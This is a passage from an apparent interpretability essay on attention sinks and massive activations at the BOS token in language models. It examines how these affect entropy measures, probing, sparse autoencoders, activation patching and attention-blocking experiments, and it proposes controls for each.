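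The paper measures this in six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. From one layer to the next, changes in the BOS token's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In Llama-3-8B, removing what one early feed-forward block added to the BOS token kept its length within twice that of other tokens. The sinks disappeared, and normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (The paper places this block in layer 0, whereas other researchers trace the massive activation to layer 1. The earlier block may prepare the token for the later one.)

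The paper interprets these results as the model compressing its representations in the middle layers and expanding them again near the end. The theorem doesn't fully support this interpretation, because it doesn't limit how varied the other rows can be. The experiment on Llama-3-8B suggests that most of the apparent compression is due to one token. The paper doesn't report the entropy of the unchanged model's representations with the first row left out, which would be a more direct check.

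The BOS state is the same for every text, so it can't help a classifier tell texts apart. This matters for the paper's explanation of why simple classifiers trained on hidden states were most accurate at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, which it attributes to compression. If a classifier uses the average over all tokens, BOS only adds a constant, which the classifier's bias can cancel, and if it uses the last token, the BOS state isn't part of its input. The middle layers may still be better because sinks limit mixing there, or for reasons unrelated to the sink.

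Measures like these already affect practical choices. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) takes its features from layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, partly because the hidden states seem to collapse at layer 11, where the first token becomes more dominant. This apparent collapse is a poor reason to reject layer 11 unless it remains when the first token is excluded. Layer 10 may well be the right choice anyway, since the paper also cites numerical stability and earlier findings that favour middle layers.

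Leaving out position 1 is not always enough, because models such as Llama-2-7B also have massive activations at a full stop or line break. It is safer to exclude any token whose hidden state has a norm many times the layer's median. A fixed cutoff wouldn't work in every model, because in Gemma 7B, for example, hidden states start out with large norms at every position, and the BOS token stands out because the other norms shrink.

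### Autoencoders and patching

The same problem can affect sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rebuild hidden states from a small number of features, hoping that each feature will have a clear meaning. Training usually penalises squared error. In the middle layer of the invented example, an autoencoder that rebuilt the first token perfectly and returned zero for all the others would recover 99.4% of the total squared length, despite having learned nothing about the text. Training and scoring the autoencoder without the sink tokens avoids this.

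Researchers studying circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task, commonly use activation patching. They copy a hidden state from one prompt's run into another's and see whether the answer changes. At the BOS token the two states are identical, so patching has no effect, however much the model relies on the sink. But deleting the token or setting its state to zero may disrupt many heads at once. The results can differ because patching tests whether a position carries information that differs between the prompts, while deletion tests whether the model needs the position at all.

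### Blocking attention may create a new sink

Another way to trace information is to stop a token from attending to its context. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". To test whether "Tower" gathers information from the words before it, a researcher blocks its attention to them, and the model no longer answers "Paris". This suggests that "Tower" needed that information.

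The masking results suggest another possibility. When Kiya and colleagues forced a token to attend only to itself, it developed massive activations and became a sink. If the same happens to "Tower", its normalised hidden state will be nearly the same as that of any other sink token. Later tokens then lose access to the context "Tower" gathered and most of the word's own information. They may also shift attention from the first token to the new sink. Any of these changes could cause the wrong answer.

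This is an inference from the masking results, not a finding about any particular attention-blocking study. It applies only if the block covers all earlier tokens in all or most heads, because blocking a single earlier token still lets the others mix in. The block probably also has to include the early layers, which account for most of the effect that Kiya and colleagues found.

A simple precaution is to record the length of the blocked token's hidden state and the attention it receives from later tokens. If neither rises sharply, the block has probably not created a sink. If they do, the following controls could help:

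- **Keep BOS visible.** A token that can attend only to BOS and itself is in the same situation as a token at position 2, apart from its distance to BOS. Tokens there rarely develop massive activations.
- **Replace the attention output instead of masking.** The researcher can run the model on many unrelated texts, average the attention outputs at the same position and layer, and insert that average. This removes the information from the context but keeps the output close to an ordinary blend.
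- **Isolate an irrelevant token.** If blocking all attention from "is" to earlier words does as much damage as blocking it from "Tower", the new sink may be responsible, provided that "is" has no role of its own in the answer.

The second control probably separates the two effects best, because it changes what the token receives without giving it the first token's unusual output. But an average over many texts may be less varied than any real output, so repeating the test with an output from a single unrelated text would be a useful check.
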